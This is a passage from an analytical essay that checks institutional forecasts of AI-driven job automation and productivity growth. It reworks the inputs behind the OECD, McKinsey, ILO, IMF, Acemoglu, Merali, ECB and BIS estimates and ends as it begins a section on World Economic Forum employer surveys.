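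*Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) also builds on the 2013 expert assessment, but it uses finer occupational categories and measures closer to the abilities that Frey and Osborne had considered hard for computers. The finer categories came from the Canadian part of the survey, according to Quintini's 2019 slides of the same title. The paper's estimate, averaged across a larger group of countries, was that 14% of jobs were at high risk. The rise from 9% to 14% therefore again came from changes in method and scope.

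OECD's *Ensuring good jobs for all* adds that another 32% of jobs had a 50% to 70% probability of automation. A 50% cut-off would have put 46% of jobs at high risk, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's 47%, although the two figures cover different countries. Most of the apparent disagreement between "half of all jobs" and "one in seven" is therefore about jobs in the middle of the scale, where a small change in the estimate or the cut-off reclassifies millions of workers.

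The OECD's 2023 estimate that 27% of workers are in the occupations at highest risk of automation rests on new ratings. Lassébie and Quintini asked AI experts to rate, from 0 to 5, how far technology could replicate 98 skills and abilities. They then averaged the ratings for each occupation, weighted by how important O*NET considers each skill. Green reports that the note to the OECD's chart defines the occupations at highest risk as the top quarter of the resulting ranking. A quarter of occupations will employ roughly a quarter of workers unless they are unusually large or small, so the figure would have been close to 25% whatever ratings the experts gave. It is therefore not good evidence that the risk doubled in five years, as a comparison with the earlier figure would suggest.

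The original study gives 28% rather than 27% only because it covers more countries. Press reports made the definition of high-risk jobs sound more demanding than it was. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, described them as jobs that use more than 25 of 100 easily automated skills, which would have made 27% a real measure of what AI can do. *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (Lassébie and Quintini, 2022) provides better evidence on that question, reporting that only 18% to 27% of the skills in the highest-risk occupations are highly automatable.

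None of the four figures (47%, 9%, 14% and 27%) reflects ChatGPT, because the experts behind the newest one gave their answers in 2021. The sequence therefore contains almost no information about how institutions respond to new evidence on AI. The figures also aren't independent, since the 2016 and 2018 studies both rely on Frey and Osborne's judgements about 70 occupations. If those judgements were wrong, the more careful calculations in those two studies could not correct them.

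### McKinsey's dates

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (June 2023) counts hours of work, so its totals don't depend on a cut-off. It splits about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities, such as communicating with others about operational plans. Experts estimate when technology will match a typical person on each of a range of capabilities, and when it will match a top-quartile person. McKinsey uses these dates to estimate when technology could do each activity. It then allows time to build a working product, for the product to become cheaper than the worker, and for firms to adopt it.

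In 2017 McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate activities that take up about half of working time. In 2023 it raised the share to between 60% and 70%, mainly because it had reassessed how well technology understands language. It had thought that technology might match a typical person's understanding in 2027 at the earliest, and after ChatGPT it moved that date to 2023. This matters because about 40% of work activities need at least that level of understanding.

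The 2017 share, however, describes the technology of 2017 and the 2023 share that of 2023, so both could be right, and the new share isn't a revision as defined here. The forecast date is a better test. In 2017 McKinsey expected half of all work activities to be automated between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint of 2053. The 2023 range runs from 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey calls this an acceleration of roughly a decade, but the early end moved by five years, the midpoint by eight, and only the late end by ten.

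McKinsey attributes the change to its revised capability ratings, which led it to forecast earlier adoption. The mix of work activities also changed a little. The 2017 forecast concerned half of the work that people did in 2016, while the newer one uses a later mix, which *Generative AI*, a McKinsey slide deck (Singh, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2023), dates to 2021. McKinsey doesn't separate the effect of the new mix, but it is probably small, since the jobs people do change little in five years.

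The size of the revision is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than it seems. In 2017 McKinsey already believed that existing technology could do half of all work, yet it put the midpoint for automating that much 36 years away. Nearly all of that delay came from assumptions about cost, integration and adoption. A forecaster who makes such assumptions can sharply revise its estimate of AI's abilities and still move the date by only eight years. Whether the date moved far enough therefore depends mostly on adoption.

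McKinsey's Australian figures are more useful, because two editions forecast the same thing for the same year. *McKinsey examines impact of generative AI on Australian workforce* (2024), from the trade site Consultancy.com.au, compares the 2019 and 2024 editions. The share of working hours automated by 2030 rose from 19% to 27% in McKinsey's middle scenario, and from 81% to 98% at the upper end. The share that existing technology could automate rose from 44% to 62%. So an 18-point rise in the share that could be automated raised the middle forecast for 2030 by 8 points, or about two-fifths, even though firms had only six years left to adopt the technology.

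In November 2025, McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* estimated that existing technology could in theory automate about 57% of working hours in the United States. McKinsey's earlier range of 60–70% was for the whole world. The closest earlier US figures, in Singh and colleagues' slides, give automation potential by education, from 57% for people with a master's degree or more to 64%, so the national average in 2023 must have been between those two. Technology can't have become less capable in two years of fast progress. Most likely the 2025 estimate is lower because McKinsey changed its method or rated some activities more strictly, and this outweighed any gains in AI.

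### The ILO and the IMF

The ILO has also published two editions of its estimates, both covering only generative AI. The first, *Generative AI and Jobs* (2023), used OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate the tasks of each occupation in the international classification of jobs. Clerical work was the most exposed, with 24% of its tasks rated highly exposed and 58% moderately exposed. In other broad groups, only 1% to 4% of tasks were highly exposed. The paper estimated that AI might automate 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income countries, counting separately the jobs where it would mostly help the worker.

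For the new ratings in the 2025 edition, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025, *Generative AI and jobs*) surveyed 1,640 workers in Poland and collected 52,558 judgements about 2,861 tasks. A smaller group of international experts discussed the scores until they agreed, and an AI model used the results to rate the remaining tasks. The ILO also replaced its two groups with four levels of exposure, called gradients, and two categories for jobs with little or no exposure (charted in Gmyrek, *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*).

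The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* estimates that one in four jobs worldwide, and 34% in high-income countries, have some exposure to generative AI. The ILO's 2023 figure of 5.5% for high-income countries included only jobs that AI might automate, so the two figures do not show a sixfold rise. The highest exposure gradient in the new index is closer in meaning to the old automation group. It covers 3.3% of jobs worldwide, according to a European Commission summary of the index (Párraga Pérez, 2025). This is between the 2023 figures for low-income and high-income countries, so the ILO's estimate of the share of jobs most at risk may have changed very little.

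It is hard to tell how much of the remaining change comes from better AI and how much from different raters. GPT-4 rated tasks from written descriptions, while Polish workers rated tasks they knew. A clerical task may score lower in 2025 because the workers noticed a difficulty that GPT-4 missed, even if the technology has not changed.

The IMF has hardly published a series of estimates. In January 2024 its staff estimated that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. They started from the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median. They then divided the exposed jobs by whether AI seemed more likely to assist the worker or to replace them. The IMF's 60% for advanced economies is therefore higher than the ILO's 34% for high-income countries mostly because they set different thresholds for exposure, though the IMF also counts AI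 other than generative AI.

The World Bank was still using these figures in 2026. An unchanged number after two years of fast progress isn't necessarily a sign of anchoring, because a median cutoff, like the OECD's top-quarter cutoff, only ranks occupations against each other. If IMF staff redid the calculation with ratings for today's models, the total would change only if the order of occupations or the mix of jobs had changed. The IMF's 40% is useful for comparing countries, since a country with many office workers gets a higher share than one with many farmers, but planners can't use it to judge whether AI can do more work than it could in 2024.

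### Which occupations changed places

The ranking of occupations by exposure to automation changed after language models arrived, though how much depends on which earlier ranking is used. Nine years before ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne expected the first wave of automation to reach transport, logistics, office support and factory work. They thought jobs requiring creativity or social intelligence were safe for a decade or two, noting that chatbots could not yet convince the judges of an annual Turing test competition that they were human. They were more prescient about software, writing that algorithms might eventually learn to program better than people.

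McKinsey's 2023 reassessment reversed much of this order. The share of time that technology could automate rose from 16% to 49% for managing and developing people and by 34 points for applying expertise, but changed much less for physical work. In Singh and colleagues' figures for the United States, generative AI raised automation potential from 28% to 57% for workers with a master's degree or more and from 54% to 63% for those who had not finished high school, narrowing the gap from 26 points to 6. In Australia, McKinsey's 2019 list of the most affected sectors included retail, construction and manufacturing. By 2024, professional, scientific, educational and financial work was at the top.

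Before ChatGPT, Felten, Raj and Seamans had already ranked business professionals, managers, and science and engineering professionals among the workers most exposed to AI, using an index based on AI's progress between 2010 and 2015. When they reweighted the index for language models in 2023, the order changed little, although teaching occupations rose to the top. Clerical work also remains the most exposed in the 2025 edition of the ILO's estimates, but highly digital jobs now rank near it.

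Rankings of AI exposure and rankings of automation risk disagree because they measure different things. The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans measures the overlap between a job and AI's abilities, which could equally mean that AI helps workers or replaces them. Frey and Osborne, and later Lassébie and Quintini, asked whether technology could take over the work, and a single skill that is hard to automate can prevent that. In Green's chapter, which contains both rankings, managers are among the most exposed to AI but also among the least at risk of automation, because much of their work was still hard to automate. Language models made some of the skills that had been hard to automate easier to automate, so rankings of automation risk had to change more than rankings of exposure.

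An institution that updated its forecast after 2022 should therefore have raised professional work in its ranking of jobs at risk, especially if it had started from Frey and Osborne's ratings. McKinsey did, but in the OECD's 27% estimate, construction, farming and fishing are still at the highest risk. Anyone who uses that estimate to decide which workers will need retraining for generative AI is relying on a ranking that predates ChatGPT.

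### Whether the new figures fit the old ranges

Most of these institutions gave no range to test their new figures against. The table sorts the changes by cause and tests the new figures where a range was given.

| Change | New ratings of AI? | New rule or scope? | Inside the old range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, US: 47% (2013) to 9% (2016) | no | workers' own tasks replace job titles | no range |
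| High risk, OECD: 9% to 14% (2018) | no | finer job categories, more countries | no range |
| High risk, OECD: 14% to 27% (2023) | yes, from 2021 | top quarter replaces 70% cut-off | no range |
| McKinsey, half of work automated: 2053 to 2045 | yes | newer mix of activities | midpoint yes, early end no |
| McKinsey, Australian hours automated by 2030: 19% to 27% | yes | none reported | yes |
| ILO, high-income countries: 5.5% to 34% | yes | any exposure replaces automation only | no range |
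| IMF, world: 40%, repeated in 2026 | no | no | unchanged |

The 2016 study's figures of 6% for Korea and 12% for Austria show how countries differ, but they don't measure how wrong the average might be.

McKinsey's new midpoint of 2045 is well inside the old range of 2035 to 2070, but its new early date of 2030 is five years before the earliest date in the 2017 edition. That edition's early scenario already used aggressive assumptions for everything, including AI's abilities, costs and speed of adoption. McKinsey also now dates the language understanding milestone to 2023, when it had previously thought 2027 was the earliest possible year. Its experts in 2017 had therefore been too sure that language would take at least another decade.

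Despite this surprise, McKinsey narrowed its range from 35 years to 30, explaining that experts had become more confident about when the capabilities would arrive. Some narrowing is reasonable as a date gets closer, but experts who have just been too cautious about the most important capability have reason to extend the early end of their range. McKinsey moved that end only half as far as the late end.

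The Australian range has the opposite problem. The new middle figure of 27% passes the test easily, but so would almost any other, because the old upper end was 81%. With 2030 six years away instead of eleven, the upper end should on average have moved closer to the middle figure, but it went from 62 points above it to 71. The 2024 edition's upper end of 98% of working hours excludes almost nothing, so it is little help to an employer in Sydney planning how many jobs to have in 2030.

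## Models that turn task estimates into economic growth

To budget, a finance ministry needs to know how much more the economy will produce, not just how many tasks are exposed to AI. Since 2024, several institutions have converted task estimates into growth forecasts with a short multiplication that Acemoglu published in April of that year. Forecasts of AI's gain over a decade made this way range from 0.7% to 20%. Most of the inputs are public, so anyone can redo the calculations and find which input accounts for the difference.

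### The formula

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share profitably automated × labour cost saving × labour share

Imagine an economy that produces $100 of output a year and pays it all out to workers and owners of capital. With Acemoglu's inputs, the tasks exposed to AI account for $19.90 of that. Firms find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, worth $4.58. Labour makes up 57% of their cost, or $2.61, and the rest pays for equipment, buildings and software. AI saves 27% of the labour, or 70 cents. The economy can now produce the same output with $99.30 of labour and capital, or about 0.7% more with the original $100:

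0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

Acemoglu's working paper gives 0.71%, probably because of rounding, and the version published in 2025 gives 0.66%. Lane (2026), the ECB's chief economist, quotes the 0.66% figure in *AI and the euro area economy*.

Economists can add up savings in this way because of a result Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in one task raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times the task's share of GDP. Firms will also use more of the cheaper task, but this adds almost nothing to a small gain because they had already chosen the cheapest arrangement they could find. The formula's error is negligible for a 27% saving on 5% of the economy's tasks, but not for much larger savings.

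Acemoglu took the first three inputs from other researchers' studies. The 19.9% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, the researchers affiliated with OpenAI who rated whether a chatbot could halve the time a task takes. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated which tasks a system could do for less than the workers cost. The 27% is an average of two early trials. ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% in one trial, and an AI assistant helped call centre staff resolve 14% more problems an hour in the other.

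Those two trials measured different things. Resolving 14% more problems an hour cuts the time per problem by 12% (1 − 1/1.14 = 0.12), so the correct average saving is 26%. The error is too small to matter here.

### From 0.7% to 20%

In December 2025 the Yale economist Ali Merali put new numbers into the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). Merali first ran an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each did a task that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of a trial. Merali randomly assigned them one of thirteen language models or no AI, and paid a fixed sum for acceptable work plus a bonus for good work. People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, which amounts to working 81% faster, and experts gave their work higher grades. Each year of progress in the models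 cut the time taken by another 8%.

Merali then projected the trend forward. After five more years, a task would take 0.92^5, or 66%, of the time it takes with current models, so workers would be 1.813/0.66 = 2.75 times as productive as people without AI. That is a gain of 175%, which Merali uses as the average for the decade. Merali also drops the 23%, on the grounds that running a model costs almost nothing next to a professional's wage and is getting cheaper. The result is

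0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

or about 20%, against Acemoglu's 0.7%. The other two inputs are the same in both calculations, so the two changes account for the whole gap. Dropping the 23% multiplies the answer by 1/0.23, or 4.3, and replacing 27% with 175% multiplies it by 6.5. Together they make it 28 times as large.

But 175% is a productivity gain, and the formula uses a cost saving. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time, so the saving is 64%. Labour in exposed tasks is only 0.199 × 0.57, or 11%, of GDP, so the formula could not give Merali's 20% even if AI did all of that labour for free. The table separates this error from the real disagreements.

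| Change | Calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.7% |
| AI saves 64% of labour, not 27% | 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.636 × 0.57 | 1.7% |
| Firms use AI for every exposed task | 0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57 | 7.2% |
| The 175% gain stands in for the saving | 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 | 19.9% |

Better AI accounts for a factor of 2.4, wider use for 4.3 and the mix-up for 2.8. Hulten's approximation is poor for savings this large, so 7.2% isn't exact either. Output would rise by about 8% if firms did not shift towards the cheaper tasks, and by about 12% if they shifted enough to keep spending on those tasks constant. Both figures are more than ten times Acemoglu's.

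Whether that is plausible depends mostly on the missing 23%. Without it, the calculation assumes that every firm will use AI for every exposed task within five years. Besides paying to run a model, a firm has to connect it to its systems, train staff and check the output. Merali's participants also gained little on tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, and that gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They had only simple chatbots, so the result probably understates what AI agents can do. Given this evidence, and because Merali's tasks were all short, applying the 81% to all exposed work is generous.

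### Goldman Sachs and the BIS

Goldman Sachs made its forecast a year before Acemoglu's paper, using a different method. As Cunningham summarises it, the bank's economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET, up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. They left out outdoor and physical jobs. They assumed that AI would probably replace a worker if at least half of the job's tasks were exposed, and assist the worker if 10% to 49% were. They estimated that about two-thirds of current jobs had some exposure and that AI could substitute for up to a quarter of current work. They then extended this count to the whole world to get the figure of 300 million exposed jobs.

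The Goldman Sachs forecast has no equivalent of Acemoglu's 23%. It covers the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, so Goldman Sachs assumes adoption instead of estimating it. Multiplying its 15% rise in US labour productivity by 0.23 gives 3.5%, or about 2.3% in TFP after dividing by 1.5. With the same allowance for adoption in both forecasts, the gap between Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu shrinks from about fourteenfold to about threefold.

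Briggs and Kodnani compared their forecast boost of 1.5 points a year to the boosts from the electric motor and the personal computer. They noted that earlier booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. The forecast therefore has no fixed dates, and slow growth in the 2020s could not be evidence against it. A later Goldman Sachs estimate values a 15% productivity gain at $4.5 trillion a year for the US economy, in 2024 dollars, so the bank kept the size of its forecast and updated only the prices. Without a start date, it's hard to say whether the bank was anchoring on its first forecast, because faster or slower progress in AI might change only when the ten-year boost begins.

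In 2024, Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) took their figure for AI's effect on productivity from existing estimates, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year. They chose the top of the range and used a model of the whole economy to calculate the effects on output and inflation. In the model, industries buy from one another, so a productivity gain in one lowers costs in the others, and firms respond by investing more. After ten years, GDP in the model is almost 30% higher, about twice the increase from compounding 1.5 points a year.

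That doubling is partly suspect because the BIS model seems to count the gains from extra equipment twice. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points are for labour productivity, which already includes those gains, but the model seems to treat them as TFP and then add the extra investment on top. The paper is useful as a study of how a productivity boom would affect inflation, but its 30% is not evidence of how large the boom will be.

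### The OECD, IMF staff and Penn Wharton

The OECD's 2024 estimate for the United States, by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, starts from tasks, as Acemoglu's does, but adds the links between industries. It sums three effects. AI makes some industries more productive, their customers benefit from cheaper supplies, and spending then shifts towards the industries that AI has not improved, which reduces the total. If accounting becomes much cheaper and haircuts don't, haircuts take up a larger share of spending, and overall growth depends more on hairdressing, where productivity grows slowly.

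The OECD uses a 30% saving per task, barely above Acemoglu's 27%, but its estimated gain in total factor productivity of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year is roughly four to nine times his. Nearly all of the difference must come from wider exposure and adoption and from the links between industries. A better trial of how much time AI saves would therefore not resolve the disagreement.

The 2025 edition covers the G7 countries and estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 pp a year to labour productivity growth in countries with high exposure and wide adoption, such as the United States and Britain. For several of the others, the gain is up to 50% smaller. The 2024 range for labour productivity was 0.4 to 0.9, so the lower end did not change and the upper end rose by 0.4. The revision looks like a doubling if the new range is compared with the 2024 headline of 0.25 to 0.6, which is in a different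 unit. The 2025 edition also covers seven countries instead of one and uses three scenarios instead of five. Both papers start from US Census Bureau data, from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, showing that fewer than 5% of US firms used AI. The share in that survey was approaching one in five by 2026, so the OECD would have good reason to raise its lower end if it repeated the exercise with current data.

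IMF staff stayed closest to Acemoglu, with Florian Misch and colleagues using his figures of 19.9%, 23% and 27% in their 2025 paper on Europe. Those inputs alone can't produce their preferred estimate of about 1% over five years. The three figures multiply to 1.2%, and multiplying that by the labour share would give 1% only if workers earned 81% of all income. The preferred scenario must use a higher value for at least one input, and Misch and colleagues did draw on pooled evidence about which tasks AI can do.

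The shorter period matters more than the inputs. Acemoglu's formula gives a total gain, and the forecaster chooses how many years to spread it over. Spreading Acemoglu's 0.71% over five years instead of ten doubles the yearly gain from 0.07 to 0.14 pp, and only the rest of the difference from the IMF staff's 0.2 pp comes from different inputs. Misch and colleagues chose five years because they thought the method couldn't capture the deeper changes that come later. That is a sensible reason, but the choice made Europe's prospects look better than America's. They also estimated that regulation could reduce Europe's gain by over 30% if it halved AI's usefulness in the tasks it affects.

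The Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2025 estimate uses the same 23% on a third timetable. For Acemoglu it is the share of exposed tasks that firms will automate within ten years, and for Penn Wharton it is the share they will *eventually* automate. The result is

0.42 × 0.23 = 0.097

or about 10% of GDP. The saving on those tasks starts at 25% and climbs to 40% over the coming decades. Multiplying 0.097 by 0.40 gives 3.9%, close to Penn Wharton's 3.7% for 2075. Its figure for 2035 is only 1.5%, because by then it expects just 40% to 50% of workers to be using AI. Penn Wharton also leaves out the separate labour share, since it assumes that the exposed share of GDP equals the exposed share of labour income. With Acemoglu's 57%, its gains would be little more than half as large.

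Three forecasters use the same study of computer vision to describe conditions after five years, after ten years and in the long run, so at most one of them can be right about the timing.

### The ECB's steady figure

The ECB has published or presented estimates for the euro area in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the headline has hardly changed. The first came from Antonin Bergeaud, an economist at HEC Paris, at the bank's annual forum. Bergeaud (2024), in *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*, used Acemoglu's formula with four different inputs:

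0.43 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.48 = 0.029

This is 2.9% over ten years, or 0.29 percentage points a year, about four times Acemoglu's figure. The larger exposed share raises the estimate by a factor of 2.2, the larger automated share by 1.7 and the larger saving by 1.3. The euro area's lower labour share partly offsets these increases.

Bergeaud's 43% comes from the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, and an occupation counts as exposed if it scores above the mean. Like the IMF's 40%, the figure would therefore hardly rise as AI improved. As a check, Bergeaud had GPT-4 rate 16,937 O*NET tasks and got 52%. The 35% saving reflects the call centre trial, in which workers' gains roughly doubled as they got used to the assistant.

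The reasoning behind the 40% is puzzling. Bergeaud found that in 40% of exposed occupations, more than half of the tasks would be hard to automate. Read literally, this leaves 60% that firms could automate at reasonable cost, which would raise the total to 4.3%, but Bergeaud multiplies by 0.4. The number is better supported by its rough match with another projection by Svanberg and colleagues, in which computer vision gets 20% cheaper every year. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a projection in which costs fall more slowly. Bergeaud's full range is 1.3% to 4.5%, and its lower end uses Acemoglu's 23% and 27%.

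In March 2025, Bergeaud, González-Torres Fernández and two colleagues returned to the estimate in an ECB blog post, *AI can boost productivity*. They began with a gain of 3.5% over ten years. Adjusting for either each country's readiness for AI or the quality of its infrastructure, education and institutions reduced the gain to 3.1%. Adjusting for both reduced it to 2.9%. They attribute the 3.5% to Bergeaud's 2024 paper, but that paper's central estimate was 2.9% without either adjustment, and they don't explain the difference.

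In March 2026, Lane presented new estimates by ECB staff. They assume that AI raises productivity by 40% in exposed tasks, and that these tasks make up 40% or 50% of GDP, a share that either stays constant or grows by ten percentage points over the decade. If AI spreads as slowly as earlier technologies, 40% of employees will use it after ten years and TFP will grow about 0.2 pp a year faster. If it keeps spreading as it did in the first three years after ChatGPT, the gain will be 0.3 to 0.4 pp a year. Reuters, in *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026), reported this as a rise in productivity growth of more than 4 percentage points over the next decade, but that figure must be the cumulative rise in the level of productivity, probably in the most favourable scenario.

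On 4 December 2026, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić gave the same range in Paris, saying that fast and broad adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year and slower adoption roughly half that (Stanciuc, 2026, *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*).

Between the first and last of these estimates, the software tasks that the best models could do went from less than an hour of human work to more than a day. A forecast that stays at 0.3 looks anchored. The best defence of the ECB's forecast is that it depends on how quickly firms use AI, and firms change more slowly than models do. Lane reports that two-thirds of firms in an ECB survey had employees using AI, but only 7% used it significantly. In the other firms, a better model can't do much for productivity until the firm reorganises its work.

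The staff's inputs also changed more than the headline figure. Multiplying the inputs for the slow scenario, with Bergeaud's labour share, gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.48 = 3.1%, or 0.31 pp a year, rather than the published 0.2. The staff probably converted the 40% productivity gain into a 29% cost saving, which gives 0.22, whereas Bergeaud had used the 35% gain without converting it. If that is right, the staff raised the inputs but corrected the method in a way that lowered the result. With Bergeaud's method, their fast scenario would give roughly 0.4 to 0.6 pp a year instead of 0.3 to 0.4. The ECB's figure for AI would probably have risen between 2024 and 2026 without the better method.

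Lane concludes that the scenarios differ mainly because of the speed of adoption. This is partly a result of what the staff chose to vary. Adoption differs a lot between the scenarios, initial exposure differs by a quarter, and the gain per task is 40% in all of them. Merali's participants worked 81% faster, which saves 45% of the time on a task, compared with 29% for a 40% gain. With the larger saving, the fast scenario would give about 0.5 to 0.6 pp a year. Merali's short tasks may well exaggerate the gain, but a forecast that leaves out the uncertainty about AI's abilities can't account for improvements in them.

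The share of euro area workers who use AI in their jobs also rose, from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to an ECB survey reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The slow scenario assumes that 40% of employees use AI after ten years, but adoption passed that level in the third year. The fast scenario allows for smaller rises each year after the third, and 52% fits it well. The slow scenario is already wrong by the staff's own measure, yet Vujčić still offered it as the alternative in December.

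The ECB could fairly reply that a worker who sometimes asks a chatbot for help hasn't adopted AI in the sense that matters for growth, but the same objection applies to the fast scenario, which uses the same survey. Hours saved would be a better measure. If 52% of workers each save about three hours of a 37-hour week, as the typical user does, AI already saves about 4% of working time. With a labour share of 48%, that would be worth 2% of output, more than half the gain in the fast scenario over a whole decade. But workers may overestimate the time they save, and they may not spend it on more work.

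The ECB is right to emphasise adoption, but its fixed gain per task and its outdated slow scenario look like anchoring. The evidence for that is thin, because Vujčić repeated the staff's March range, which leaves only two separate estimates to compare, Bergeaud's and the staff's. The new range also lies inside Bergeaud's old one of 0.13 to 0.45 percentage points a year, one of the few cases where an institution gave a range wide enough to test and the next estimate fell within it. The ECB would show updating more clearly if it gave probabilities for the two scenarios. If it had thought them equally likely in March, the survey should by now have moved its average of the two towards the fast one.

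### The same few studies

Acemoglu's formula spread quickly, and so did his inputs. The table shows where each forecast got its numbers.

| Forecast | Exposed share | Share automated or used | Saving or gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 19.9%, Eloundou | 23%, Svanberg | 27%, call centre and writing trials |
| Bergeaud, 2024 | 43%, Felten | 40%, own ratings, compared with Svanberg | 35%, call centre trial |
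| IMF staff, Europe, 2025 | 19.9%, Eloundou | 23%, Svanberg | 27%, as Acemoglu |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 42% | 23%, Svanberg | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Merali, 2025 | 19.9%, Eloundou | all | 175%, own experiment |
| ECB staff, 2026 | 40% to 60%, earlier studies | survey of workers | 40%, average of recent studies |

The row for IMF staff shows the inputs they took from Acemoglu, not those of their preferred scenario. In a single study of computer vision, Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks. If they had found 40%, Acemoglu's estimate would be 74% higher, at 1.2% instead of 0.7%. Penn Wharton's long-run gain and the gains in the IMF staff's scenarios that use the 23% figure would be higher by the same proportion.

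The estimated savings per task vary less than the totals, ranging from 25% to 40% for all except Merali's. This agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate, because most of them come from trials of models available in 2022 and 2023 and would be too low if better models save more time. Merali's experiment is the only new measurement in the table.

The totals range from 0.07 to 1.5 pp a year, a twentyfold spread that the ECB's blog acknowledged as a lack of consensus. If the institutions had copied one another, their totals would be much closer together. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on its inputs differently, and they reached a median of 0.68 pp a year, about ten times his result. Bergeaud's total can also be reproduced from the published inputs without any adjustment towards other people's forecasts.

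The BIS is the exception because it adopted a total, not just inputs. Its economists said so openly, and they had no trial of their own to weigh against Goldman Sachs's estimate. Relying on others is reasonable when one has no evidence, so this isn't herding in the strict sense. But readers could mistake the BIS forecast for independent evidence of a large effect. Its other source, the Brookings essay, also quoted Goldman Sachs's 7%, though it calculated its own 18% by assuming that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that they account for 60% of the economy.

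ECB staff face a milder version of this risk when they average estimates from the literature, because a study that several papers used counts several times.

The choice of formula affected the forecasts more than any of its inputs did. Forecasts published in 2023 had put the gain from AI at 1.5 percentage points a year or more for the United States. Those that used Acemoglu's formula after April 2024 mostly came out between 0.07 and 0.3 points, even though AI had improved. The institutions in this group had started to multiply by the share of work for which firms would actually use AI, and none of them reported discouraging new evidence about AI itself.

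### The dispute over Acemoglu's estimate

The 23% is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. Computer vision often needs a system built for one purpose, such as checking the quality of one product, and a small firm may never recover the cost. A chatbot needs much less investment. Bergeaud gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into programs firms already have, such as Excel. Bergeaud also gives the best counterargument, that firms can safely use general tools only where mistakes don't matter much, while accurate specialised ones are expensive to train. Each point is true of different tasks, but neither justifies using 23% for language models.

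Acemoglu's own method can give more than the 0.71% he presented as a maximum. Keeping his exposure and labour share but using Bergeaud's 40% and 35% for the other two inputs gives 0.199 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.57 = 1.6%, without relying on future models. His defenders can answer that the early trials chose tasks that were easy for AI, which is why he also gave a lower figure of 0.53%. Merali's results partly support this, because AI helped far less with tasks that needed several steps and outside tools.

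Another of Merali's findings should worry optimists more. On the analytical tasks, experts gave better models working alone much higher grades, and the best averaged above 6 out of 7. People who used the models got about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the best models handed in worse work than the model would have produced by itself. This fits Acemoglu's caution about adoption. Firms that give a better model to the same people in the same jobs may gain some speed and no quality. To gain more, they would have to let the AI do the whole task, which is possible but takes longer than buying access to a better model.

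Other critics accept Acemoglu's arithmetic but think its scope is too narrow. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for making claims about AI's effect on the whole economy after setting aside the most important ways it could raise growth. His formula covers AI doing existing tasks more cheaply but leaves out new products and faster research. According to Bergeaud, Acemoglu excludes these because he thinks they won't matter much within ten years.

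The central disagreement is about how much AI could speed up research, because faster research could raise the growth rate and not just the level of output. Bergeaud describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. The number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of researchers who can examine them, so researchers limit progress. AI could ease that limit by discarding the useless combinations. Lane instead cites work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti on "weak links", the tasks that stay slow and hold back everything that depends on them. For example, a laboratory that finds ten times as many promising molecules still has to run clinical trials at the usual speed.

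Both arguments can be right if weak links delay the gains from research until after a ten-year forecast ends. In that case, Acemoglu's formula gives a reasonable estimate of what firms will save on the work they already do, provided that its inputs are updated as the technology improves. It is a poor guide to growth in the 2030s and beyond. For example, if AI helps a laboratory find a drug it would otherwise have missed, the formula counts only the hours the researchers save.

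## Surveys of employers

Adoption was the weakest input in the growth models, because economists had to guess how much work firms would use AI for. The World Economic Forum asks firms directly, and has surveyed large employers for its *Future of Jobs* reports since 2016. It published the sixth on 3 December 2026. The headline figures are the numbers of jobs that employers expect to appear and disappear over the next four or five years. The net figure was +58 million in 2018, +12 million in 2020, −14 million in 2023, +78 million in 2025 and +89 million in *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026).

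### How answers become millions of jobs

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) draws on a 38-question survey of 1,043 companies, which together employ 14.1 million people in 55 economies. Heads of personnel, learning and strategy and some chief executives answered for their companies between May and September 2024. The Forum looked for companies with at least 500 employees and left out small businesses and informal work.

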